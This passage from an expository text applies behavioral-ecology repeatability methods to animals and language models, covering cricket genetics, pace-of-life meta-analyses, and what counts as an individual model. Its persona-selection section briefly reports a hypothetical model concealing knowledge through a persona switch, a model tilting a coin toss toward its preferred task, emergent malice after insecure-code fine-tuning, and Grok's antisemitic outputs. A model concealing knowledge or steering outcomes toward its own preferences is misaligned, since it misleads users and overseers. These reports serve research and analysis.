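As the standard model predicts, individuals differed much less when they had nearly the same genes. The inbred crickets were also more erratic, but that explains only a small part of the fall in repeatability. If their within-individual variance had been 3.4, like that of the outbred crickets, their repeatability would still have been only 0.19. The main comparison may understate the effect of genes, because it pooled the five inbred lines and adjusted for temperature and body mass but apparently not for line. Genetic differences between the lines could therefore have contributed to the inbred crickets' among-individual variance of 0.81.

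When Sweep and colleagues analyzed the lines separately, the among-individual variance was close to zero in three but about half the outbred value in the other two. Outside crickets might have bred with those two lines, which Sweep and colleagues consider the most conservative explanation. Testing conditions might also have varied, because they tested the lines at different times of year. The most interesting possibility is that some genotypes produce more varied individuals than others, as researchers have found in other species, in which case *Born This Way* could describe some genotypes well and others poorly.

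The test has other weaknesses. Sweep and colleagues had collected the data for a different purpose and describe the analysis as exploratory. The inbred and outbred lines also came from different wild populations, so they may have differed in variability before inbreeding began. A better experiment would start new inbred lines from the outbred population and test all the crickets together.

The crickets show that genetic differences can be a major source of personality, but not that they are always necessary. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* lists mice, pea aphids and fruit flies among other animals whose individuals differ despite having nearly the same genes. The flies differ, for example, in whether they tend to turn left or right.

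Whether these animals contradict the standard model depends on what counts as environment. If V_PE includes every lasting nongenetic influence, it includes accidents of development, and the model is true by definition. The clones then show only that V_PE can be large even when researchers have removed every environmental difference they know how to control. If V_PE includes only differences in the animals' surroundings, the model can be wrong, and the mollies suggest that it's incomplete. The narrower definition is more useful because it treats chance in development as a separate cause that researchers can try to measure.

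## The pace-of-life hypothesis and its tests

An animal's energy reserves can change within days, but another of its assets, the offspring it can still expect to have, usually lasts much longer. The pace-of-life hypothesis links lasting differences in behavior to how much of its reproduction an animal puts off until later. *Personality and the emergence of the pace-of-life syndrome concept* (Réale, Garant and colleagues, 2010) applied it to individuals within a population. At the fast end of the proposed axis, animals are bold and aggressive, have a high metabolic rate, grow quickly, breed early and die young. At the slow end, they are cautious and peaceful, grow slowly, breed late and live long. Biologists call this set of correlations a pace-of-life syndrome.

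According to *The evolution of life-history theory*, a history of the field's literature, biologists first found the axis by comparing data on many species rather than by deriving it from formal models. Dammhahn, Dingemanse and colleagues (2018), in *Pace-of-life syndromes*, describe evidence that physiology follows the same axis. Tropical birds, for example, have slow lives and low metabolic rates. Extending the axis to individuals was a large step, because a correlation among species need not hold among individuals within a species.

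### The reasoning

The argument for individuals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resources are limited, so an animal that spends more on reproducing now is less likely to survive and reproduce later.
2. Individuals in the same population resolve this trade-off differently, and the differences last.
3. Bold, active and aggressive behavior brings in more food, mates or territory but increases the risk of death.
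4. Animals that favor current reproduction should therefore be bold and aggressive, and those that favor future reproduction should be cautious.

Max Wolf and colleagues published a mathematical version of this argument in 2007. In their model, animals can breed in two seasons and must decide early in life how thoroughly to explore their surroundings. Thorough exploration reduces reproduction in the first season but improves the chance of a good site in the second. The population can evolve to contain both thorough explorers, which have more of their reproduction ahead of them, and superficial ones, which have less. Both kinds also face predators and rivals.

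Suppose a risky act gives an animal b extra offspring now but kills it with probability d, and the animal expects F more offspring if it survives. The act is worthwhile if b is greater than d × F. If feeding near a predator brings 0.5 extra offspring at a 10 percent risk of death, it is worthwhile for animals with an F below 5. If attacking a rival brings 0.6 extra offspring at a 15 percent risk, it is worthwhile for animals with an F below 4. An animal that expects two more offspring should do both, and one that expects eight should do neither. Boldness and aggression become correlated although no gene affects both directly. The correlation needn't be perfect, since an animal with an F of 4.5 should feed near the predator but avoid the fight.

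This is asset protection, which tends to even out differences in energy reserves. But in Wolf and colleagues' model, the asset depends on an early decision that the animal can't reverse, so differences between animals last. The model doesn't explain the whole proposed syndrome. Dammhahn and colleagues point out that the predictions about metabolism came from a separate idea, that metabolic rate sets the pace of life.

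### Do bold animals live fast?

Royauté, Berdal and colleagues (2018), in *Paceless life?*, combined 179 correlations from 42 studies. Of these, 53 were between behavior and life-history traits such as growth or age at maturity, and 126 between behavior and physiology. They gave a correlation a positive sign if it agreed with the hypothesis and a negative sign if it was in the opposite direction.

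| Correlations included | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Behavior and life history | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.26 |
| Behavior and physiology | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Invertebrates | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Vertebrates | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Females | −0.16 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Males | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| Raw correlations | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Genetic correlations | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |

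The overall average correlation of 0.06 corresponds to less than half a percent of shared variance. The correlations fit the hypothesis better in invertebrates, but in females they tended to run opposite to its prediction. Royauté and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons because they tested each one separately and some involved few studies. For example, if studies of invertebrates measured growth more often, an effect of growth could look like a difference between invertebrates and vertebrates.

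Growth rate was one of the few traits that fitted the hypothesis, with an average correlation of 0.23 (0.03 to 0.41). Metabolic rate had a median correlation of 0.35 with exploration (8 estimates) but −0.23 with boldness (15 estimates). Bolder animals had lower metabolic rates in most of those 15 estimates, although Niemelä and Dingemanse's meta-analysis of internal states found a weak link in the expected direction.

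### Do they die young?

Under the pace-of-life hypothesis, bolder animals should die younger, but only 9 of the 179 correlations involved life span. An earlier meta-analysis, Smith and Blumstein's *Fitness consequences of personality* (2008), found some evidence that they do. Bolder animals had slightly more reproductive success (r = 0.10, from ten studies) and slightly lower survival (r = −0.11, from five). But the five survival studies included only 222 animals, and their results varied widely. The correlation between boldness and survival was −0.32 in 60 male guppies from wild stock and 0.61 in 24 young female guppies from domestic stock. More exploratory animals survived better on average (r = 0.23, from three studies).

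Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, wanted to use correlations among individuals, but only 3 of the last 100 papers in their search reported any. They asked other researchers for raw data and estimated the correlations themselves, which gave them 125 correlations from 28 data sets on 24 species. They counted behavior as riskier if it was bolder, more active, more exploratory, more aggressive or less docile. The results below are from the preprint, and a positive correlation means that riskier animals lived longer.

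| Setting | Correlations | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Wild | 46 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Laboratory | 79 | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Animals that took more risks did not die sooner overall, and in the wild they lived longer. Bold animals can seem to survive better because researchers see or catch them more often, but Moiron and colleagues excluded data sets in which this was likely. It is less clear that the wild and laboratory results really differ, because their intervals overlap and the laboratory studies used mostly invertebrates, while most of the wild studies used vertebrates.

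Behavior explained 4.4 percent of the variance in survival in the preprint and 5.8 percent in the published version. Both figures are based on the average size of the correlations, ignoring their signs. This average is above zero whenever the true correlations vary between studies, even if the positive and negative ones cancel out. The figures therefore suggest that behavior is related to survival in particular populations, but not that risk-taking generally shortens or lengthens life.

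Moiron and colleagues consider their results not comparable with Smith and Blumstein's, which came from raw correlations. The difference matters less here than it usually would. An animal dies only once, so survival has no within-individual variance and its repeatability is 1. In the formula for the raw correlation, the within-individual term disappears, leaving

r_P = r_among × √R

where R is the repeatability of the behavior. At the average R of 0.37, the raw correlation is about 61 percent as large as r_among but has the same sign. Smith and Blumstein's −0.11 would correspond to an r_among of about −0.18. Using raw correlations therefore can't explain why one average was negative and the other positive. More likely reasons are that the older average came from only five studies, and that it covered boldness alone while the newer one combined several behaviors.

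### Acquisition and allocation

Every animal can face a trade-off between reproduction and survival without the two being negatively correlated across animals. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why with a 1986 model in which each animal acquires resources, then allocates one share to reproduction and the rest to survival. The numbers below are invented.

| | Acquired | Share for reproduction | Units for reproduction | Units for survival |
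|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acquisition: A | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Equal acquisition: B | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Equal acquisition: C | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Unequal acquisition: A | 6 | 40% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Unequal acquisition: B | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Unequal acquisition: C | 14 | 60% | 8.4 | 5.6 |

When the animals acquire equal amounts, reproduction and survival have a correlation of −1. When C acquires the most and A the least, the correlation is 0.95, even though the shares haven't changed. C puts the largest share into reproduction and still has the most left for survival. C still faces the trade-off, because it would have 8.4 units for survival if it put only 40 percent into reproduction.

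If the amount acquired and the share are independent, the covariance between reproduction and survival is

V_A × m(1 − m) − V_S × (M² + V_A)

M and V_A are the mean and variance of the amount acquired, and m and V_S are the mean and variance of the share. Differences in acquisition make the covariance more positive, and differences in allocation make it more negative. If animals acquire 10 units on average, and their shares average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the covariance is positive when the standard deviation of acquisition exceeds about 2 units.

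Moiron and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in the wild, where risk-taking animals may get more food and so be in better condition. Collared flycatchers, a European songbird, may be an example. In a study that Dammhahn and colleagues describe, birds that took more risks invested more in reproduction and survived less well, as predicted, but high-quality birds did better at both. A later meta-analysis of 193 studies found that behaviors associated with more reproduction in a study also tended to be associated with better survival, as expected if individuals differ mainly in acquisition.

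This explanation is consistent with the trade-off but not with a pace-of-life syndrome. If the animals that take risks are mostly the ones that find the most food, bold animals won't generally die young, even if reproducing early shortens each one's life.

### Poor tests and varied environments

Many of the tests were also poorly suited to the hypothesis, which concerns lasting differences among individuals. Only 32 percent of the estimates in Royauté and colleagues' meta-analysis were genetic correlations or used repeated measurements of at least one trait. Most of the others relied on the individual gambit. About half came from laboratories, where animals often have unlimited food and may not face much of a trade-off.

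Neither problem explains the results well. The genetic correlations, which should have shown the syndrome most clearly, were slightly opposite to the predicted direction, and the average among-individual correlation was close to zero. Support was no stronger in the field than in the laboratory. Moiron and colleagues' evidence against early death was strongest in the wild, where food is limited and predators are present.

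Ambiguous assays are a more serious problem. The hypothesis places fast, superficial explorers at one end of the pace-of-life axis and slow, thorough ones at the other. Researchers often score exploration by counting how many parts of an arena an animal visits in a fixed time. A high count could mean the animal is fast or thorough, so the same score could place it at either end.

The trade-off may also depend on the environment. *Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* compared mosquitofish from two populations under identical laboratory conditions. The expected correlations appeared within the slow-growing population but not within the fast-growing one. The slow-growing population was also bolder and more active and had higher metabolic rates than the fast-growing one, the reverse of the prediction. In Corsican blue tits, *Environmental heterogeneity and population differences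 in blue tits personality traits* found that birds from a deciduous wood explored faster and were more aggressive when handled than birds from two evergreen woods, which partly fits the hypothesis.

### Can the hypothesis still fail?

Montiglio, Dammhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The pace-of-life syndrome revisited*, reply that the predictions should depend on how a species feeds and what hunts it. Réale, who led the 2010 paper, is a coauthor. If an animal's main danger is running into predators, its activity and exploration should be related to its pace of life. If survival depends on escaping once a predator attacks, the relevant behavior may be how close the animal lets a predator come before fleeing. Aggression should be related to pace of life where animals fight over food, and exploration where food is patchy and soon gone.

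Montiglio and colleagues revise the predictions about metabolism in the same way. In some species, a high resting metabolic rate may reflect a greater capacity to produce energy, so the most active animals should have the highest rates. In others, energy spent on basic upkeep may leave less for activity, which would reverse the correlation. They report that studies of fish tend to support the first pattern and studies of birds and mammals the second.

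These revisions are reasonable and can make the hypothesis more precise. A researcher who knows that a fish's main danger is an ambush predator can predict, before collecting data, which behavior should be related to early reproduction and in which direction. But if researchers turn to ecology only after seeing the results, they can explain any correlation or its absence. Ecology can also explain only a limited share of the variation in the correlations. In Royauté and colleagues' meta-analysis, differences between species accounted for about 21 percent of this variation and differences between articles for 3 percent. About 75 percent was among correlations from the same article and species. Some articles may have covered several environments, but much of this remaining variation probably comes from which traits the researchers paired.

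Dammhahn and colleagues also propose a broader definition, under which a pace-of-life syndrome is any set of traits associated with the trade-off between current and future reproduction. *A development-centric perspective on pace-of-life syndromes* (2024) uses a similar one. Neither definition specifies that bold animals should live fast, so a population of bold animals with slow lives could count as having the syndrome. These definitions may be useful for organizing research, but they omit the prediction that made the 2010 version testable and that has failed as a general rule about individuals.

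The narrower, ecological versions can still be tested. Montiglio and colleagues say that the clearest challenge would be a population with an obvious trade-off between current and future reproduction but no link between behavior and life history, and that few studies have reported both. Observing a population may not be enough, because differences in how much food individuals find can hide a trade-off. Researchers could instead add eggs to randomly chosen nests and check whether those parents survive less well than the others. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in how much food they can find, so lower survival would be evidence of a trade-off. If bold and cautious birds in that population then bred at the same ages and lived equally long, the hypothesis would be wrong for that population.

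## What counts as one individual in a language model

To estimate repeatability, researchers need to test the same individuals more than once and compare them with others in a population. They can do this with tagged fish. Individual language models are harder to count, because a company may sell several checkpoints under one name, run each on thousands of machines at once, and let every customer give the same checkpoint a different character.

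At least five things could be the individual, and each choice changes what counts as a repeated measurement.

| Individual | Repeated measurement | Population | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family (a company's models of one name) | A test of another version or size | Other families | There are few families, and their members keep changing |
| Checkpoint | A test of the same weights with a new system prompt or in a new conversation | Other checkpoints | Behavior may depend heavily on the system prompt |
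| Checkpoint with a given system prompt | A test in a new conversation | Other combinations of checkpoint and prompt | The choice of prompts sets much of the variance |
| Persona | Another occasion when the same character appears | Other personas | Someone has to decide when the character is the same |
| Conversation | Another answer in the same conversation | Other conversations | Earlier answers influence later ones |

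Copies of a checkpoint are exact duplicates, which even clonal fish are not, so a thousand copies count as one individual. If the individual is instead the model family, differences between its versions count as within-individual variance, and R measures how well the current version's behavior predicts the next version's.

A checkpoint with a fixed system prompt is the closest match to a product that people use. Researchers who simulate human populations use a similar unit. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes systems in which a language model acts out a written profile for each simulated person, including one system with 8.3 billion profiles. If all the simulated people share a checkpoint, only their profiles can make them differ lastingly. In Harry and Feng's tests, fixed profiles made each simulated person behave almost the same way in every situation, far more consistently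 than real people do. Written instructions can therefore easily produce high repeatability, so high repeatability doesn't show that a simulation is realistic.

Personas are the hardest unit to re-identify. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) argues that people can recognize an answer as typical of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without identifying what produced it. A human parody or another company's model can sound like Claude, and Claude can sound like someone else when instructed to.

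Sorting answers into personas by how they sound can make the personas look consistent even when they aren't. Suppose boldness scores are pure noise that follows a bell curve. If a researcher assigns scores above the average to a "bold persona" and scores below it to a "shy persona", the difference between the two personas will account for 64 percent of the variance. To avoid this, the researcher has to identify personas by something other than the behavior under study, such as the model's instructions.

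Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so one cautious answer may lead to another. A researcher can avoid this by returning to the same point in the conversation and sampling the answer again, which is impossible with an animal. But this measures only how much chance affects the answer at that point, not whether the model would still be cautious ten questions later.

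### One data set, three repeatabilities

Suppose researchers score the boldness of many answers from many checkpoints. They test each checkpoint with several system prompts, hold several conversations with each prompt, and sample several answers at the same point in each conversation. A model for these scores extends the basic repeatability model:

score = overall average + checkpoint + system prompt + conversation + answer

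Each term after the average is a deviation from the level before it. In this invented example, the total variance of 10 consists of 2 among checkpoints, 4 among system prompts within a checkpoint, 1 among conversations with the same prompt, and 3 among repeated answers.

| Individual | Variance among individuals | Variance within individuals | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 2 | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 | 0.2 |
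| Checkpoint with system prompt | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.6 |
| Conversation | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 3 | 0.7 |

All three values of R are correct. Two answers from the same checkpoint correlate at 0.2 if they have different system prompts, at 0.6 if they share a system prompt but come from different conversations, and at 0.7 if they come from the same conversation. A company choosing a checkpoint before it has written a system prompt needs the value of 0.2. A customer who wants to know whether tomorrow's conversation with a finished product will resemble today's needs the value of 0.6.

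A study's design can hide this choice. If the researchers had given each checkpoint a single, different system prompt, they couldn't have separated the effects of checkpoint and prompt. They would have found an R of 0.6 and might have attributed it all to the checkpoints. Collecting more answers wouldn't have solved the problem. If they had averaged 100 answers from a single conversation with each checkpoint, the variance due to repeated answers would have fallen from 3 to 0.03, but checkpoints would still have accounted for only 2/7.03, or 28 percent, of the variance in the averages.

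Giving every checkpoint the same system prompt is better, but the resulting R applies only to that prompt. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of prompt variance come from effects shared by all checkpoints, as when a prompt makes every model more cautious. The other unit comes from differences in how checkpoints respond to prompts, like differences in slope between reaction norms. With one shared prompt, the common effects can't make checkpoints differ, so the variance among them is 2 + 1 = 3, and R is 3/(3 + 1 + 3), or 0.43.

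R also depends on the range of prompts. If the researchers had used the same checkpoints but more extreme prompts, doubling the prompt variance to 8, R would have fallen to 0.14 for checkpoints and risen to 0.71 for checkpoints with system prompts.

### Shoals as individuals

Behavioral ecologists have also treated units other than single animals as individuals. Clark, Waples and colleagues (2025), in *Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making*, divided 72 female guppies at random into 18 groups of four. They tested each group once a day for four days in a maze with five arms, with added noise on alternate days. The differences between groups lasted:

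| Behavior of the group | R | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average swimming speed | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Cohesion | 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| Moves between arms | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| Moves into an empty arm | 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.84 |
| Moves into an occupied arm | 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.89 |

The tracking software could follow each fish during a trial but couldn't match fish from one day to the next. The researchers could therefore re-identify only the groups, so these figures don't show how repeatable any single guppy's behavior was.

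These repeatabilities are well above the average of 0.37 for animals, and averaging over four fish doesn't explain why. Averaging four tests of one fish would raise R because it reduces only the within-individual variance, but averaging four unrelated fish reduces the within- and between-individual variance equally and leaves R unchanged. Clark and colleagues suggest that group personality may come from stable differences between the members or from how the members interact. R may also have been higher because the study was short, with tests a day apart, and each group lived in its own net throughout.

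Like a shoal's behavior, the behavior of a checkpoint with a system prompt depends on a combination of parts. The combination can be an individual if the researcher keeps the parts together and can find the same combination again. But researchers can infer little from a high R for these combinations about how a checkpoint would behave with a different prompt, just as they can infer little from a high R for shoals about how a guppy would behave in a different shoal.

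### When the individual changes under its name

Researchers who identify language models by product name may mistake a new individual for the old one, because a company can change the checkpoint or the system prompt without changing the name. An ornithologist who identified birds only by their territories could make the same mistake when a territory changed owners.

Suppose researchers test a set of products in January and again in June. If every product keeps its checkpoint and system prompt, the nested example gives a correlation of 0.6 between the two tests. If half the companies switch to an unrelated checkpoint and prompt, the expected correlation is 0.3. The researchers might conclude that language models are erratic, although the correlation fell because some individuals were replaced and none had changed. Real updates usually share much of their training with the versions they replace,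 so the drop would probably be smaller.

A product's character sometimes changes suddenly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions a brief period in which xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. The product's name didn't change. A user who saw only the answers couldn't have told whether xAI had changed the weights, the instructions or something else.

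Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that some systems even switch models within one conversation, sending one message to a standard model and the next to a model built for longer reasoning. The nested example assumes that each conversation stays with one checkpoint, so it wouldn't fit these systems.

Researchers can avoid these problems by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten such models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how exciting or how moral each word is. Even with fixed weights, they had to choose settings such as the amount of step-by-step reasoning, which they switched off in the two Qwen3 models and set low in the two gpt-oss models. Each individual in their study was therefore a checkpoint with particular settings.

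### Ten related models

Kriegmair and Wulff sampled each rating five times and had millions of ratings per scale, so they could measure each model precisely. But they still had only ten individuals.

Ten individuals give only a rough estimate of among-individual variance, however well researchers know each one's average. Suppose researchers estimate V_among at 3 from ten independent models, and V_within is known to be 5. The estimate of R is then 0.375, but the 95 percent interval for V_among is 1.4 to 10, so the interval for R is 0.22 to 0.67.

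The ten models weren't fully independent either. Two came from the Qwen3 family and two from the gpt-oss family, and Microsoft had trained another, phi-4, partly on text generated by other models. If the ten models were five pairs of near-duplicates, there would be only five independent averages, and the interval for R would widen to 0.18–0.83.

Models from different developers can also resemble each other. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the text used to train new models includes information about earlier chatbots, which appears to influence how the new models behave. Biologists have a similar problem with related animals, but they can often include a family tree in their statistical model. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to do this with language models.

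Whether the resemblance is a problem depends on the question. For a buyer comparing the models on sale this year, it is a real feature of the population, and a low V_among correctly indicates that the choice matters little. But a researcher estimating how much separately trained models tend to differ has less evidence from ten similar models than their number suggests.

The way models are sampled also affects V_among. Kriegmair and Wulff deliberately chose models that differed in developer, design and size, which may have made V_among larger than in a random sample of models in use. But they could choose only from checkpoints that developers had released. Developers probably discard many that behave oddly, which would make V_among smaller, as when a trap catches only bold animals, though the two biases may not cancel out.

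### Seeds and temperatures are not subjects

A seed is a number that starts the random choices made during sampling. A researcher could run one checkpoint with one system prompt 200 times, using a new seed each time, and describe the runs as 200 participants. Ecologists call this kind of mistake pseudoreplication.

In the nested example, the 200 runs would be 200 conversations with the same checkpoint and system prompt. The variance among them would be 1 and the variance within them 3, so R would be 0.25. This would show that conversations differ consistently while they last. But the same seed wouldn't make the model bold in another conversation, so a seed has no lasting behavioral type. The sample size for any claim about language models in general would be one, because all 200 conversations use the same model.

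The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely words. It is a context, so a model tested at five temperatures is still one subject. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely word, and repeated answers should be identical. If this removed the 3 units of answer variance and changed nothing else, R would rise from 0.2 to 0.29 for checkpoints, from 0.6 to 0.86 for checkpoints with system prompts, and from 0.7 to 1 for conversations. These increases would come from switching off a source of variation, which researchers cannot do with a stickleback.

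### Philosophers on what the subject is

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls the sequence of computations that carries the conversation forward a thread.

Beckmann and Butlin summarize Chalmers's reasons for thinking that neither an abstract model nor a particular computer is a good candidate for the individual. The model doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. One conversation may move between computers, and each computer handles many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea of a virtual entity with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but is still one cart to the shopper.

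Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, objects that nothing persists through the conversation except its text. Ten replies might come from ten data centers, so he considers it an illusion that the user is talking to one lasting companion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes much richer information than the text from each position to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st word or word fragment draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. They think this favors treating one model's part in one conversation as the individual, so switching models mid-conversation would introduce a new individual.

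But a second computer with the same weights can recompute this information from the text. The text, the weights and the settings are therefore enough to predict behavior, and it makes little difference which computer produced the earlier answers.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the exchange between user and model. In their view, it can survive a change of model if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation better than simpler descriptions do. They argue that this is plausible but not proven, since it depends on a disputed theory of what it takes to have a mind. If the user helps to create the character, R describes pairs of users and models. To compare the models themselves, a researcher would have to give every model the same scripted user.

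Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor that can play many roles. On this view, there may be no single individual behind the characters. Beckmann and Butlin object that the role-play picture understates how far training gives a model one default character. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes Shanahan on another possibility, which ties selfhood to the underlying model but makes each of its simultaneous instances "a separate candidate for selfhood in its own right". Shanahan also suggests that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context, in which case no single unit would suit every study.

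### A checkpoint as a population of personas

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop the role-play idea into the persona selection model. A language model first learns from a huge body of text to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then makes some versions of one character, the Assistant, more likely than others. The result is a probability distribution over possible Assistants, which the system prompt and the conversation narrow further.

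On this account, a checkpoint is more like a population than a single fish. In the nested example, the variance among system prompts and conversations would come from differences in which Assistants each context selects.

Marks and colleagues doubt that personas explain everything a model does, and one of their examples shows why the choice of unit matters. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer most questions as Alice and questions about those Olympics as Bob. Neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know about them. Researchers would therefore find two honest individuals if they studied personas, but one that conceals what it knows if they studied checkpoints.

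The Assistant's traits can also appear outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude usually prefers and one that is harmful. The model completed the message with the result that chose the preferred task 88 percent of the time and with the other result 1 percent. This could mean that the Assistant's traits affect how the model writes other characters, or that the underlying model has preferences of its own.

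One commenter on *The persona selection model* thought that its supporters could have explained the opposite evidence just as easily. Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, which supporters attribute to a malicious persona. If the model had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful. The commenter proposed publishing predictions before the results are known, which would settle more than either argument. Another commenter expected the distinction between the Assistant and the underlying model to break down as companies train models more heavily to succeed at tasks.

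Researchers can measure repeatability without settling these philosophical disputes about what, if anything, has a mind. They need only a unit that they can find again and compare with others, and it should match what they want to predict.

### What a study has to state

Readers can interpret an R for language models only if the study states:

- what the individual is, and how the researchers knew that it was the same one in each test, for example from saved weights or from a dated version number and the full system prompt
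- what changed between repeated measurements, such as the sampled answer, the conversation or the wording of the question
- which population the individuals came from, how the researchers chose them, and which ones share a developer or training data
- the temperature and other settings, and whether they were the same for all the models
- the variance at each level that the study measured

For the nested example, the researchers might report that they tested 30 checkpoints from 20 developers at a temperature of 1, giving each checkpoint 10 system prompts from real products, with 5 new conversations per prompt and 3 answers per conversation. They would also report the four variances as 2, 4, 1 and 3, so that readers could calculate R for any of the three units.

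## How consistent language models are across repeats and contexts

Several studies from 2026 tested many language models repeatedly, and their results come close to the repeatabilities and cross-context correlations that behavioral ecologists estimate. But consistency over time means something different for language models, because a saved checkpoint doesn't age. Five answers sampled within a minute are as informative about it as five sampled over a year.

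### One study's bias is another field's personality

The ten open-weight models that Kriegmair and Wulff studied produced 74.9 million word ratings on 14 scales. For each scale, the researchers split the variance with this model:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-by-word + residual

Their names for the terms come from psychology, and a behavioral ecologist would use different ones.

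| Term | What it measures | Name in the study | Name in behavioral ecology | Average share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | How all the models rate a word | Trait | Shared effect of the context | 32.1% |
| Model | How high one model rates words in general | Bias | Intercept, or behavioral type | 51.0% together with the residual |
| Model-by-word | How one model departs from both on a particular word | Idiosyncrasy | Individual-by-context interaction | 16.9% |
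| Residual | How one model's ratings of one word vary | Residual | Within-individual variance | (see bias) |

"Trait" is the most confusing name, because here it refers to a property of the word being rated, not the model. If every model rates "explosion" as more exciting than "pillow", the models are responding to context in the same way, like fish that all wait longer when they smell a predator.

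Kriegmair and Wulff looked for individuality in the idiosyncrasy term, which accounted for between 4.8 percent of the variance (for how positive a word is) and 34.0 percent (for how masculine or feminine it is). In data they simulated without the interaction it measures, the term accounted for less than 0.033 percent, so chance can't explain the result.

They set bias aside because people often differ in how they use a questionnaire's scale. Someone who agrees with every statement, for example, isn't necessarily extraverted. This precaution is sensible for word ratings, because a model that rates every word as exciting may just tend to give high numbers. But an ecologist would look for personality in the bias, because it is the model's average level relative to other models. If the score were how often a model gives in when a user disagrees, nobody would want to subtract the model's average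 first.

Without knowing the size of the bias, we can't tell from the other figures how well models keep their order from word to word. After the shared effect of the words is removed, 67.9 percent of the variance remains. If bias made up 10 percentage points of that, repeatability for a given word would be 26.9/67.9, or 0.40, and the models' expected ratings of two different words would correlate at 10/26.9, or 0.37. If it made up 30 points, the two figures would be 0.69 and 0.64. With no bias, repeatability for a given word would still be 0.25, but a model's rating of one word wouldn't help predict how it compares with other models on another.

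Some of the idiosyncrasy may also come from how models use the scale. A model that uses extreme numbers more often than others will rate exciting words higher and calm words lower. The bias term doesn't account for this because it shifts all of a model's ratings equally. But if models differed only in this way, their departures from the consensus would all follow the same pattern, and one model's departures would predict another's about as well as its own. Kriegmair and Wulff tested this by using departures on 13 scales to predict those on the remaining one. A model's own departures explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as those of the other models.

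The study used one prompt for each scale, so the results include each model's reaction to that wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist if the words appeared in a larger context, and whether the differences predict anything else the models do.

### A hundred answers to the same question

The effect of wording is easier to see in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models listed possible uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers wrote ten versions of the request and sampled 100 answers to each version from each model. An automated system rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer.

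The last three rows of the table follow from the shares above them. Like an adjusted repeatability, they leave out the average effect of each prompt.

| | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Variance among prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Variance among repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Repeatability with the same prompt | 0.83 | 0.65 |
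| Correlation between single answers to two prompts | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between models' expected scores on two prompts | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Models therefore differed repeatably in both behaviors and mostly kept their order when the wording changed. Prompts had a large effect on originality, but much of that effect was common to all the models.

Originality looks more repeatable than the number of ideas partly because of how Haase and colleagues scored it. They averaged originality over all the ideas in an answer, about 48 on average, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the number of ideas is a single count per answer. Both repeatabilities are well above the animal average of 0.37, but a fish's four tests take place on different days, with different amounts of food in its stomach, while a model starts every new conversation in the same condition.

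The ten prompts were also less varied than the contexts in most animal studies. All ten concerned the same bottle, and four only made minor changes to the basic request, such as adding spelling errors. It is also unclear whether originality is a disposition. A model may produce more original ideas because it is more capable, just as a fish may leave its refuge sooner because it swims faster.

Haase and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 40.3 to 41.6 percent for the share of variance in originality due to differences between models. They resampled the answers but kept the same 12 models, so the interval describes only those models. If the 12 were a random sample of independent models, and the other variances were known exactly, the interval would run from about 26 to 67 percent. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the sample included related models such as GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2,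 and two versions of Qwen 3 235B.

### The same task in two conversations

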